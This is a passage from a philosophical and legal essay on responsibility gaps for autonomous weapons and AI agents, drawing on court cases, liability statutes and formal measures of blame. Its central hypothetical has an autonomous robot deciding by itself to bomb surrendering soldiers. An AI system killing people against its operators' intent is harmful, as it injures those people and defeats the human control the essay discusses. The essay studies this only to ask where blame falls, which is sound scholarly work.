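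Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, thinks that answers of this type don't address the worry about responsibility gaps. The worry is that no individual user is morally responsible, after the event, for the outcome, and it remains even if somebody is responsible for having risked harm. Oimann makes this objection to other philosophers, but it also applies to Himmelreich.

Oimann discusses Himmelreich alongside those who rely on the military chain of command, and worries that they may blame commanders unfairly, just for their position. Commanders train human soldiers, but other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. To be blamed fairly, a commander must also have known, or should have known, that a certain action would cause a particular bad outcome. Himmelreich can reply that everyone knows such weapons make mistakes. This reply is convincing if the commander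 is blamed for the risk, but not if the commander is blamed for the bombing of these soldiers on this road.

Responsibility for a risk may also be too small to cover the harm that results. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility there is on the leading theories and how much there should be according to people's firm intuitions. Its cases include disasters such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which it finds that individuals were responsible, but not enough, even together, to cover all the harm. If an activator took a small, sensible risk and forty people died as a result, the mismatch would be large.

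Tracing could extend Ruth's blame from the risk to the deaths. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. Someone who does wrong while drunk may lack direct control but can still be indirectly to blame, because they could have prevented the wrong while sober. If nobody is even indirectly to blame, what happened was an accident. Ruth could likewise be to blame for the killing itself, because she could have prevented it by leaving the robot off. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that a person is blameworthy for a consequence only if they caused it, so on their view Ruth is to blame for the deaths only if she caused them. A defender of the modal analysis could use the but-for claim instead, but then Ruth would escape blame again whenever Omar was standing by.

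Veluwenkamp and Hindriks shift the discussion to "control gaps", where a machine has less moral control than it should have for what it can do. They think people have a duty to close these gaps before anyone gets hurt. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and splits it into a problem about knowledge and a problem about misaligned control. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doesn't assume that somebody is responsible for every event, and suggests that the real issue may be how to distribute risk.

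A bridge example that Oimann takes from Simpson and Müller makes this last view attractive. Engineers reasonably decide not to make a bridge strong enough to survive a once-in-a-century rainstorm. If such a storm destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is responsible for the deaths. The soldiers' relatives could reply that the robot, unlike a storm, decided to kill. But that is a reason to blame the robot, and it's less clear why it should also be a reason to blame Ruth.

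What would satisfy the relatives depends on what blame is. *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects the debate to an older dispute about "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment toward people who wrong us. If blaming Ruth means demanding that she justify what she did, she can explain why she took the risk. If it means resenting her as the killer of these particular soldiers, responsibility for the risk isn't enough.

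The argument from lack of control is still used, now about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users can't be responsible for a crime their agent commits, because they can't predict how it will act even though they prompted it. A natural reply, based on Himmelreich's distinction between the risk and the particular outcome, is that users can decide whether to run a program that might commit a crime, even if they can't predict the crime itself.

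Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, want users to control more than whether the program runs. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, too many for her to approve individually. She sets rules and values for it in advance and specifies when it must hand a decision back to her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the rules. If it causes harm anyway, she is answerable even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

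This is similar to Himmelreich's verdict on the mountain rescue, and the head of the research group has far more control than someone with only a switch. But it can't give Ruth control over the killing. If her rules determined what the robot did, it wouldn't be autonomous in the sense Champagne and Tonkens need. If they only influenced the robot, she could make a killing less likely but wouldn't control whether this one happened. Her answerability would depend on the precautions she could have taken beforehand, including leaving the robot off.

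International law similarly distinguishes authorizing an attack from controlling it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that states can be held responsible for the decision to authorize an attack, but only because the body that authorizes it is an organ of the state, not because the state controls the attack. Individual commanders are harder to hold responsible. The paper reports that the leading authority points against inferring that a commander should have known what a weapon would do from knowledge of its documented capabilities, and a weapon acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

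## A syringe, a diesel tank and a self-driving car: how the law treats those who make harm possible

Criminal courts often deal with people who made a harm possible without directly bringing it about, and they don't use the plain modal analysis. Suppose a woman asks her neighbor to collect her husband from the station, and the husband dies in a crash on the way home. He would have lived if she hadn't asked, but it would be absurd to say she caused his death. The example comes from the UK Supreme Court's *R v Hughes* (2013), which distinguishes a but-for condition from a "legally effective" cause.

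Hughes was driving his family home in a camper van. His driving was faultless, but he had no insurance and no full license. An overtired man who had taken heroin swerved across the road, hit the van and died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing the man's death by driving while uninsured and without a full license. The court held that Hughes hadn't caused the death, even though his driving was a but-for condition of it, he had chosen to drive, and he was breaking the law by doing so. The other car might just as easily have hit a tree, and nobody would then say that planting the tree had caused the death. To convict Hughes, a jury would have needed to find a fault in the driving itself that contributed more than minimally to the death. Driving at 34 miles an hour in a 30 zone could be enough if he could have stopped in time at 30.

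So fault and a but-for condition together weren't enough, because Hughes's fault had nothing to do with how the man died. Drivers must carry insurance so that people they injure can get compensation, and the blank check rule would similarly ensure that a robot's victims have somebody to turn to. If Ruth switches on a robot without vouching for it, she is in some ways like an uninsured driver. She has broken an important rule, but breaking it didn't cause the death. If she is to blame for the killing, it must be because something was wrong with switching on that robot in those circumstances.

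### The syringe

Hughes's lawyer also relied on a principle from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). If one person creates a situation and a second person, who isn't working with the first, freely, knowingly and deliberately exploits it, the first is normally not criminally responsible for the result. Lawyers say the second person's act breaks the chain of causation. The court held that this principle didn't help Hughes, because the other driver was reckless but hadn't deliberately killed himself.

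The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided the leading English case on the principle, *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, in 2007. *Causing trouble* (2007), a legal blog's commentary on the decision, quotes the agreed facts. Kennedy lived in a hostel, where another resident, Marco Bosque, asked him for something to help him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed Bosque the syringe. Bosque injected himself, gave the syringe back and soon afterwards stopped breathing.

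Bosque presumably wouldn't have injected that dose if Kennedy hadn't prepared it. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction. The prosecution had to base the manslaughter charge on an unlawful act, and it chose giving someone a noxious substance. The judges held that Kennedy hadn't administered the heroin, because Bosque had injected it himself, and that Kennedy hadn't caused Bosque to take it either, because Bosque was an adult who knew what he was doing and could have refused. They ruled that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely injects the drug and dies.

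They also overruled an earlier case in which a man held a belt tight around a drug user's arm during the injection. Physical closeness to the act made no difference as long as the user chose to inject.

The UK Supreme Court emphasized in Hughes's case that the question in Kennedy's case was what had caused the injection, not what had caused the death. Bosque chose to inject himself but didn't choose to die. The distinction matters less for the robot that bombs the surrendering soldiers, because it chooses to kill them. If its decision counts as free and informed in the legal sense, the principle applies directly to the killing.

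The judges explained the principle by quoting the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who argued that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but doesn't cause them to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. This notion of cause is narrower than Lewis's, on which Kennedy clearly was a cause of the injection. It also differs from Hall's notion of production, since the principle applies whether or not a physical process runs from the first person's act to the second person's decision. Judges treat responsible people as the starting points of causal chains, whatever the metaphysics of their decisions.

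The principle can protect someone who wanted the harm to happen. The Court of Appeal case *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) concerned a man who had pretended to love an older man, Peter Farquhar, while planning Farquhar's death to benefit from his will. Farquhar died after taking a sedative and drinking strong whisky that Field had given him. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. Judges upheld the conviction on appeal in 2021, reasoning that Farquhar's decision to drink wasn't properly informed, because he thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him. They compared him to a weak swimmer who goes into the water because a false friend has promised to help.

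In April 2026, a differently composed Court of Appeal disagreed. Farquhar had known that he was drinking whisky, and there was no evidence that he drank it because he was counting on Field to rescue him. Field's secret intention therefore didn't make Farquhar's choice less free or informed, and the judges thought the decision in Kennedy's case had required the earlier court to quash the conviction. They also found that the trial judge had misdirected the jury in other ways. If Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, this would have been a straightforward murder case, but nobody had asked the jury to decide whether he had. The judges gave the prosecution permission to ask the Supreme Court whether the principle in Kennedy's case needed reconsidering.

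Suppose the second judgment is right about the law. Someone who gives a friend whisky in the hope that it will kill him still seems morally to blame if it does, even though a court would say that the friend's own choice caused the death. A defender of the modal analysis could cite this as a case of blame without causation, but it supports the importance of intention more than that of but-for conditions. It would be odd to blame a host who poured the same whisky out of ordinary hospitality, even if the death depended on it just as much.

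### The diesel tank

In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), the House of Lords held the company liable for polluting a river even though somebody else had decided to open the tap. Empress kept a tank of diesel in a yard that drained into the river. A wall around the tank would have contained any spill, but the company had run a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the wall, apparently because drawing oil from there was more convenient. The tank's tap had no lock. In March 1995 somebody opened it, and the whole tank emptied into the drum, across the yard and into the river.

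Nobody found out who had done it. Some local people were hostile to the company, and a public inquiry about a disputed footpath was due the next day. It could have been a stranger acting out of malice, or it could have been an employee. The courts held that Empress was guilty of causing the pollution either way.

Lord Hoffmann, who gave the main judgment, set out how magistrates should approach such cases. The High Court quoted his guidance in *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003). The prosecution must identify something the company did, but keeping a tank full of diesel counts, and it needn't have been the immediate cause of the pollution. Magistrates shouldn't ask what "the" cause was, because a vandal and a company can both have caused the same spill. If the spill also required someone else's act, they should ask whether that act was a normal fact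 of life or something extraordinary. If it was normal, the company still caused the pollution, even if nobody could have foreseen that such an act would happen to this company or in this way.

If Kennedy's judges had used this test, they might well have decided against him, since there is nothing extraordinary about a man injecting heroin that he has just asked for. The cases were decided differently because the offenses were different. Kennedy was charged with manslaughter, which labels someone a killer. Empress was charged under a water pollution law that applies to anyone who "causes or knowingly permits" pollution. Only permitting it requires knowledge, so a company can be guilty of causing pollution without knowing about it. Such a law is meant to make businesses keep dangerous liquids out of rivers, which includes guarding against people like a vandal who opens an unlocked tap. It would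 defeat that purpose if the vandal's free choice automatically cleared the company.

The judges in Kennedy's case therefore wrote that the House of Lords hadn't meant its pollution decision to set general rules about causation. Lord Hoffmann himself had said that whether someone caused a result depends on why the question is being asked.

Under the pollution law, a company can cause a spill without having done anything wrong. In the 2003 High Court case, a tire burst on a dairy company's milk tanker. Debris broke a safety rail, the rail sheared off a pipe, and about 4,000 liters of milk escaped. The driver pulled over beside drains that led to a brook. The trailer was well maintained and had an extra valve beyond the required standard. The court still held that the company had caused the pollution, because burst tires are rare but ordinary. It also held that the company could have a defense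 for emergencies, even though it had caused the pollution, if the driver had pulled over to protect people's lives.

This approach would suit Champagne and Tonkens well. Empress had to guard against interference of any kind, just as their activator must answer even for unfamiliar kinds of harm. If a legislature made it an offense to cause death by releasing an autonomous robot, judges could reasonably hold that a robot's decision to kill is a normal fact of life with such robots, and so convict the activator. That would treat her act as a cause, and the judges would not need a separate modal analysis.

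If judges called the activator's act a cause of the harm, that wouldn't show that she deserves blame. They would be relying on legislators' decision that people who release robots should bear the risk of what the robots do, so it would be circular to cite the judges' conclusion as evidence that the legislators were right. The moral question is whether the activator ought to bear that risk, and whether bearing it means deserving blame or only having to pay.

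### Why helpers need a law of their own

If a free choice breaks the chain of causation, people who help criminals don't cause their crimes, so judges need the law of complicity to convict them. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish gave the standard explanation in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). A helper is guilty because the main offender, called the principal, committed a crime and the helper intentionally took part in it. Williams made the same point in a passage quoted in Kennedy's case, writing that principals cause, while accomplices encourage or help. If people who encouraged a crime also counted as causing it, they would be principals too, and there would be no need for a separate category of accomplices.

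Complicity doesn't require the help to have been necessary. Someone who holds a ladder for a burglar is an accomplice even if the burglar could have climbed up without it. So if the law of complicity applied to Ruth, it wouldn't matter that Omar was ready to press the second switch.

It requires more fault, though. Kadish (1997) points out in *Reckless Complicity* that people who cause a death can be guilty of manslaughter if they were reckless, and sometimes if they were only negligent, whereas a helper usually has to intend to help with the crime. Some jurisdictions accept knowledge instead. California's supreme court did not when it reversed the conviction of a man who had described the contents and layout of his sister-in-law's home to two men who then burgled it. The trial judge had told the jury that knowing their plan was enough to convict him.

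Kadish illustrates one reason for the rule with a bedridden employee who needs papers from his employer's safe. The employee gives the combination to a man he knows to be a career burglar and asks him to fetch them. He realizes that the burglar may come back for the money, and later the burglar does. The employee took a bad risk with his employer's property, but he didn't mean to take part in a burglary, so he isn't as culpable as a burglar. Another reason is that ordinary life would become difficult if people had to worry about every crime their lawful actions might help someone commit. Kadish thinks the real basis for the rule is an individualist ethic on which people aren't responsible for what others do. He describes this ethic as deeply ingrained but open to moral question.

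Ruth knows her robot might kill people it shouldn't, but she doesn't intend it to. So even if the robot were a human soldier, her foresight wouldn't normally make her an accomplice to the killing.

English judges once accepted something close to the argument for the modal analysis. If several people attacked a man together and one of them killed him, the others could be guilty of murder just because they had willingly joined in and carried on while realizing that one of them might kill. Kadish objected that this made people guilty of murder without the state of mind that murder requires. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule in 2016, holding that foresight can be evidence of intention but isn't a substitute for it. Even under the old rule, the attackers had already joined in a crime, unlike an activator who sends a robot on a lawful mission.

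Kadish thinks that reckless help could justify a conviction for a crime of recklessness, such as manslaughter. He develops Williams's example of a father who gives his son the car keys to go and buy gasoline. In Kadish's version, the father knows that his son is just learning to drive, is unusually bad at it and likes to take wild risks. The son goes for a joyride and kills someone. Williams had objected that the father was reckless only in handing over the keys, while the crime concerns reckless driving. Kadish answers that both took an unjustified risk with other people's lives, and that the father is culpable enough for manslaughter, although the son may deserve a heavier sentence.

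This is probably the closest case in the law of complicity to the activator's. Handing over the keys, like switching on a robot, gives another agent the means to do harm, and the father neither wants the harm nor controls it. He is culpable because the risk was substantial and he had no good reason to take it. If the son had been a careful driver for years, the death would have depended on the keys just as much, but nobody would accuse the father of manslaughter. Kadish stops short of recommending that legislators adopt a general rule against reckless help, because he thinks the United States already overuses its criminal law.

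Complicity also requires that somebody else committed a crime, which might not be true in an activator's case. Injecting heroin wasn't a crime in England, so Bosque had committed no offense that Kennedy could be an accomplice to. Kennedy had neither caused the injection nor helped with a crime, so he wasn't guilty of manslaughter. An activator would be in the same position if her robot's action broke the chain of causation, as a person's can, but robots couldn't commit crimes.

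### Is the robot more like Bosque or like a child?

In Kennedy's case, the judges listed exceptions to the principle that a free choice breaks the chain of causation. The exceptions cover the young, the vulnerable and people who aren't fully responsible for their actions, as well as cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Animals don't make responsible choices at all. If a man trains a dog to steal purses, or gets a six-year-old to put poison in somebody's cup, a court will treat the theft or poisoning as his own act, even if the child hesitated and could have refused.

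Champagne and Tonkens treat the robot's autonomy as enough to cut the causal link between the activator and the killing. Sparrow's robot seems to fit Hart and Honoré's description of an act that breaks the chain. Nobody forced it to bomb the soldiers, it had reasons to, and it knew they were surrendering. But the principle is about responsible agents, and the responsibility gap arises only if the robot isn't one.

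The principle depends on whether the second person was capable of a responsible choice, not on whether anybody can punish him for it. If a man borrows a gun, murders someone and then shoots himself, no court can punish him, but his decision still breaks the causal chain between the lender and the murder. This case doesn't fit one possible explanation of the principle, that the first person is relieved of responsibility only because the second takes it over. On that explanation, a robot that can't take responsibility would relieve nobody.

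This creates a dilemma for Champagne and Tonkens, who rule out blaming the robot because it can't suffer. If the robot can still make responsible choices, as the dead gunman could, its decision breaks the causal chain between the activator and the killing, but people can blame the robot even if they can't usefully punish it. If being unable to suffer means it can't make responsible choices, its decision no more breaks that chain than a child's would.

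They could reply that freedom breaks the chain of causation, whereas responsibility requires both freedom and the capacity to suffer. Their robot is free but can't suffer. This view is consistent, but the legal principle doesn't support it. A young child can choose freely in the ordinary sense, and judges still don't let an adult who supplied the means use the child's choice as a defence.

Sparrow also likens autonomous weapons to children, specifically child soldiers. An officer who arms an eight-year-old and sends him on patrol can't expect a court to accept that the boy's decision to shoot broke the causal chain between the officer's act and the death. If the comparison holds, the lack of control over the weapon, which Sparrow stresses, wouldn't break the chain either.

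An unbroken causal chain isn't enough to make the activator guilty. The man who uses a child as a poisoner intends the victim to die, whereas Ruth doesn't intend her robot to kill prisoners. She is more like someone who leaves a loaded gun with a child. To convict that person of manslaughter, a prosecutor would normally have to prove recklessness or gross negligence. So if the law treats the robot like the child, its autonomy doesn't automatically excuse Ruth, but she isn't guilty merely because the killing would not have happened without her.

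### Two laws about machines that act by themselves

In 2025, California passed AB 316, which bars defendants in civil lawsuits from arguing that an artificial intelligence caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to people who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone. Its definition of AI covers systems with varying degrees of autonomy that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, so a system needn't have anything like free will to count.

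Defendants can still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability and arguments that somebody else was partly at fault. The person suing still has to prove their case. AB 316 therefore doesn't make a user liable just because the harm would not have happened without them. It only prevents defendants from treating an AI's decision the way Bosque's was treated, as relieving everybody who acted earlier of liability.

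The line between the banned argument and the permitted evidence may be hard to draw. Suppose Ruth's robot harms someone in California and the victim sues her. She can't defend herself by saying that the robot did it by itself. But she may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, perhaps because it makes its own decisions. The court would then have to accept the robot's unpredictability as evidence about foreseeability without accepting its autonomy as a defense. This is at least coherent, since whether the harm was foreseeable affects whether Ruth was careless, while who made the final decision may not.

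The arrangement under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to vouching. Before a self-driving car can be authorized for use on the road, it must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or a software company. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to do the job. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and in 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

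As with the blank check, the machine can't lawfully operate by itself until someone is in place to answer for it. The arrangement is public and made before anyone gets hurt, so no one has to search for a volunteer after a crash. A company also takes on the role knowing that its cars may go wrong.

However, the person in the driver's seat who switches on the self-driving feature (the "user-in-charge") is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself. There are exceptions, and the user-in-charge remains responsible for things like insurance. A crash may well depend on this person switching on the feature, just as the killing depends on Ruth pressing the switch. Champagne and Tonkens would blame the person who presses the switch, whereas Parliament protected that person and gave the responsibility to a company that can change how the car behaves.

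The company's responsibility doesn't make it to blame for each death either. If its cars drive badly, regulators can order it to fix the problem or put things right for those affected, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. But the company commits those crimes only if it does something wrong besides putting its name to the car. So the Act, like vouching, settles in advance who must answer for a machine, but it doesn't support the idea that vouching for the machine, or switching it on, is enough to deserve blame for a killing.

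The Act also couldn't be used to accept responsibility for the robot that Champagne and Tonkens have in mind. To pass the self-driving test, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. A machine that might decide for its own reasons to run people over would fail, even if someone were willing to answer for it.

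## Measuring the activator's share with numbers

Champagne and Tonkens conclude that "quite a bit of blame" falls on the activator because the killing would not have happened without her. They are inferring an amount of blame from a yes-or-no claim. In support, they quote a remark about causal contribution, which is the second sentence of Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017). Bernstein writes in the first sentence that people seem to be morally responsible only for what they cause.

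Bernstein turns this into a principle called Proportionality, on which an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their actual causal contribution to it. A note contrasts actual contributions with merely counterfactual ones. So someone who wants to analyze blame "modally instead of causally" can't simply use the principle. They could use it if they accepted Lewis's theory, on which dependence is a kind of causing, but they would then need that theory to determine how much each agent contributed, and Bernstein argues that it can't.

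### Two assassins and five soldiers

Bernstein imagines two assassins who don't know about each other and shoot the same victim. In one version, a single bullet is enough to kill him. In the other, he is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him. Bernstein asks whether each assassin is more responsible in one version than in the other. The two versions have the same structure as Ruth and Omar's two switches and two keys.

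If causing a death means transferring energy, each assassin supplied all the energy needed to kill the ordinary victim but only half of what was needed to kill the hardy one. If it means that the death depended on what the assassin did, each assassin contributed more to the hardy victim's death, because the hardy victim would have lived if either assassin had not fired, while the ordinary victim would have died anyway. Bernstein finds no principled rule for choosing between these answers, and argues in *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy* that if causation is indeterminate, moral responsibility is too. On either answer, each assassin's share depends on how hardy the victim is, which neither assassin controls. Bernstein calls this "proportionality luck".

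One of Bernstein's cases seems to help Champagne and Tonkens. Five soldiers each have a button, and a weapon aimed at innocent children will launch only if all five press. Four press, one refuses, and the children live. The soldier who refuses seems to deserve great credit. If so, perhaps a soldier who presses deserves a lot of blame when all five press, but the other four would then deserve just as much.

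Lewis's simple theory treats causation as all-or-nothing, so it can't rank causes. Theories that allow degrees of causation tend to assign the wrong degrees. For example, Bernstein describes a soldier who presses her button by dancing on it. She transfers more energy than a colleague who uses a finger, but she is no more responsible for the launch.

Lewis's later theory measures how much changes in the cause would change the effect. It works badly for a case in which a scientist hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for testing and a politician breaks into the control system and launches it. Small changes in how the scientist placed the weapon would have altered the launch more than small changes in how the politician pressed the button, yet the politician seems more responsible. Champagne and Tonkens might welcome this case, since the person who pressed the button gets most of the blame. But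 Bernstein admits that the politician's malice partly explains this reaction, and Ruth has no malice.

Bernstein concludes that no leading theory of causation captures the differences in contribution that matter morally. Other philosophers are more hopeful. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the everyday idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, accept a proportionality principle and argue that the relevant amount is how close a cause comes to being sufficient for the effect, rather than necessary for it. Their view would weaken the argument from necessity. Pressing the switch was necessary for the killing, but it was far from sufficient if only one activation in fifty leads to a killing.

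So Bernstein's paper doesn't support the step from "it would not have happened without her" to "quite a bit of blame". Computer scientists and logicians have proposed measures that might support it.

### How many things would have to change

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) begins with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was critical, because the candidate would have lost if that supporter had switched sides. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was critical, but each would have been if five other supporters had switched. Chockler and Halpern therefore still count each vote as a cause of the victory, but a weaker one.

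Their degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. It is 0 if the agent's act wasn't a cause. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each supporter of the winner scores 1, the maximum. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so each scores 1/6.

If five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon and all of them do, each scores 1. If three people press at once and any one press would have been enough, each scores 1/3, because one person's press would make a difference only if the other two held back. The scores add up to 5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the measure doesn't divide a fixed quantity of responsibility among the people involved.

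When Ruth is alone with the switch, she scores 1, but so does everyone else whose act was necessary, including the engineers and the surrendering soldiers. Chockler and Halpern say "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. They deliberately exclude intentions and alternative actions, although they think moral judgments need both.

Chockler and Halpern also consider giving some contributions more weight than others. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give both people a score of 1/2 and suggest that weights could make the first more responsible. This seems to be a mistake, because the porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing, so both should score 1 by their formula, with or without weights. Weights affect a person's score only when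 something else would have to change before that person's act became critical, so they can't give Ruth a different score from an engineer who was just as necessary.

If Omar is waiting at the second switch, Ruth's score depends on a modeling choice. Omar never pressed, so we can keep that fact fixed and imagine Ruth refusing. Nobody then switches the robot on, and she scores 1. But that situation is strange, because Omar was ready to step in. If we rule it out, we have to make Omar unwilling before Ruth's refusal would keep the robot off, and her score falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern allow both approaches in a similar story about two children throwing rocks at a bottle.

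They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent, before acting, should expect to have. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if each rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, all ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10.

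Suppose that switching on Ruth's robot carries a 2% risk that it will kill someone, and that leaving it off carries none. Before she switches it on, there is a 2% chance that she will end up with responsibility 1 for a killing, so her degree of blame is 0.02. Chockler and Halpern also mention calculating expected responsibility after the event, which gives 1 once Ruth knows that her robot has killed the soldiers. They report that legal theories differ over which state of knowledge matters, including what the agent should have known. Champagne and Tonkens presumably need the later figure, since they think she is to blame only once the robot does something bad.

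### A risk of two percent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the act with its alternatives directly. They take the probability of the bad outcome if the agent does what she did and subtract its probability if she does something else, counting a negative result as zero. Then they reduce the difference if the alternative would have been costly:

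blameworthiness = difference in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less cost matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is partly subjective. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any alternative act.

The cost term handles cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and let him die. The difference in probability is 1, but few people would blame Bob much, and if N is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, the formula brings his score close to 0. It does the same for an activator forced at gunpoint to press the switch.

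If Ruth loses nothing by refusing, her blameworthiness for the killing is 0.02 − 0 = 0.02. In a second case, Omar is at the second switch and has a 0.9 probability of pressing it if she refuses. If the robot would be equally dangerous in his hands, her refusal leaves a risk of 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%. Her blameworthiness falls to 0.02 − 0.018 = 0.002, a tenth of what it was, although she does the same thing. With two such substitutes acting independently, it falls to 0.0002.

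Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result "somewhat disconcerting" in an example where many fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse. If each fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish whatever he does, each may score much less than an equal share of the blame. They propose scoring the fishermen as a group, which could easily have acted differently and so scores close to 1. By the same reasoning, everyone willing to switch on the robot, taken as a group, scores 0.02, however many substitutes there are. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure could help divide a group's score among its members, but leave the details to further research.

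Another alternative may also matter more than refusing. Suppose Ruth would lose her job if she refused, at a cost of 60, but could have spent a week testing the robot first, at a cost of 10. Testing would have cut the risk to 0.5%. With N set at 100, comparing pressing with refusing gives 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, and comparing it with testing gives 0.015 × 0.9 = 0.0135. The higher figure counts, so Ruth's score now comes from failing to test the robot rather than from failing to leave it off. This seems right, but the but-for claim alone doesn't give this result, because it compares pressing only with not pressing.

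The probabilities can be the ones Ruth should have had in mind, even if she didn't. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use such probabilities for a drunk driver who sincerely thinks an accident unlikely, or a lazy doctor who hasn't read the warnings about a drug. If the robot's manual gives the risk as 2% and Ruth never opened it, she still scores 0.02.

This measure is probably the closest quantitative equivalent of a modal analysis, since it compares what would happen if Ruth pressed with what would happen if she refused, and ignores the process that leads to the harm. But it also ignores whether the harm occurs, so Ruth's score for a killing is still 0.02 even if the robot never hurts anyone. The score measures how much she raised the risk, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat it as one ingredient of moral responsibility, to be combined with actual causation and intention.

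A high score also doesn't mean that the act was wrong. By this definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even if diverting it was right. Ruth would score 0.02 whether she sent the robot out to rescue a thousand people or to win a bet.

### Having a strategy to prevent it

Naumov and Tao come closest to the wording of the modal claim. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), they say that a group, which can be a single person, is blamable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group had a strategy to prevent it. A strategy is a choice of action for each member that rules out the outcome whatever anyone else does.

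They build a formal logic on this definition, with one operator for "true however the game goes" and another for "this group is blamable for this outcome". Some axioms are easy to accept. Nobody is blamable for something that didn't happen, and the empty group is never blamable, because it can't prevent anything. Other axioms are more surprising. If a group is blamable, so is every larger group that contains it, so Ruth and the army's cook are jointly blamable for anything Ruth is blamable for alone. If a group is blamable for an outcome on one occasion in a game, it is blamable whenever that outcome occurs in the game.

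Their opening example is a real 2018 shooting in California, in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin with a gun that the girl's grandfather hadn't locked away. If the grandfather hid the gun, the girl would live, and if he left it exposed, she might live or die. He was blamable because she died and hiding the gun would have prevented her death.

Ruth's situation has the same form. If she leaves the robot off, it kills nobody, and if she presses, it may or may not kill. When it kills, she is blamable even though nothing determines the robot's decision, because the logic allows for actions with several possible results.

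But the definition also makes the parent in Champagne and Tonkens's babysitter example as blamable as the grandfather, because it leaves out how likely the harm was and whether the risk was reasonable to take. Naumov and Tao connect blameworthiness with negligence, but leaving the gun out was negligent because it endangered a small child, and the formal model doesn't include that danger.

Adding a second person at the switch matters more here than it does for the but-for claim. If Ruth and Omar press at the same moment and either press is enough, neither could have prevented the killing alone, so neither is blamable individually, but the pair is blamable because they could both have refused. If the robot needs two keys and each of them holds one, either could have prevented the killing, so each is blamable and so is the pair.

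Suppose that Omar has a switch but would never have pressed it. The killing would not have happened without Ruth, so the but-for claim is true. Yet Ruth had no strategy that guaranteed the soldiers' safety, because Omar *could* have pressed his switch if she had refused. She therefore isn't blamable, and the smallest blamable group is Ruth together with Omar, who did nothing. Anyone who turns the 2023 passage into a logic has to choose between what others would have done and what they could have done, and the second choice excuses Ruth even though Omar would never have pressed his switch.

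Naumov and Tao's *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) extends the logic to players who lack information. They later explain why this matters with a game of drawing straws. Bob picks one of two straws without knowing which is short. One choice would have prevented the bad result, but it would be unfair to blame him for not making it. To be responsible, a player must also know which strategy would have worked. Ruth meets this condition because she knows the robot can't kill anyone if she leaves it off.

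### Gaps, keys and lakes

The straw game appears in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), where Naumov and Tao study decisions made in several steps. They distinguish two kinds of responsibility gap. One, which Champagne and Tonkens write about, arises when something that isn't a moral agent does harm. Naumov and Tao analyze the other, in which no single participant ever had a strategy to prevent the outcome.

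The main example is the launch of American Minuteman II missiles. The president authorizes the launch, and then two officers must simultaneously turn keys that are 12 feet apart. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have stopped them. The definition doesn't distinguish between the three, just as the modal analysis didn't distinguish between the president who signs for a robot and the soldier who deploys it.

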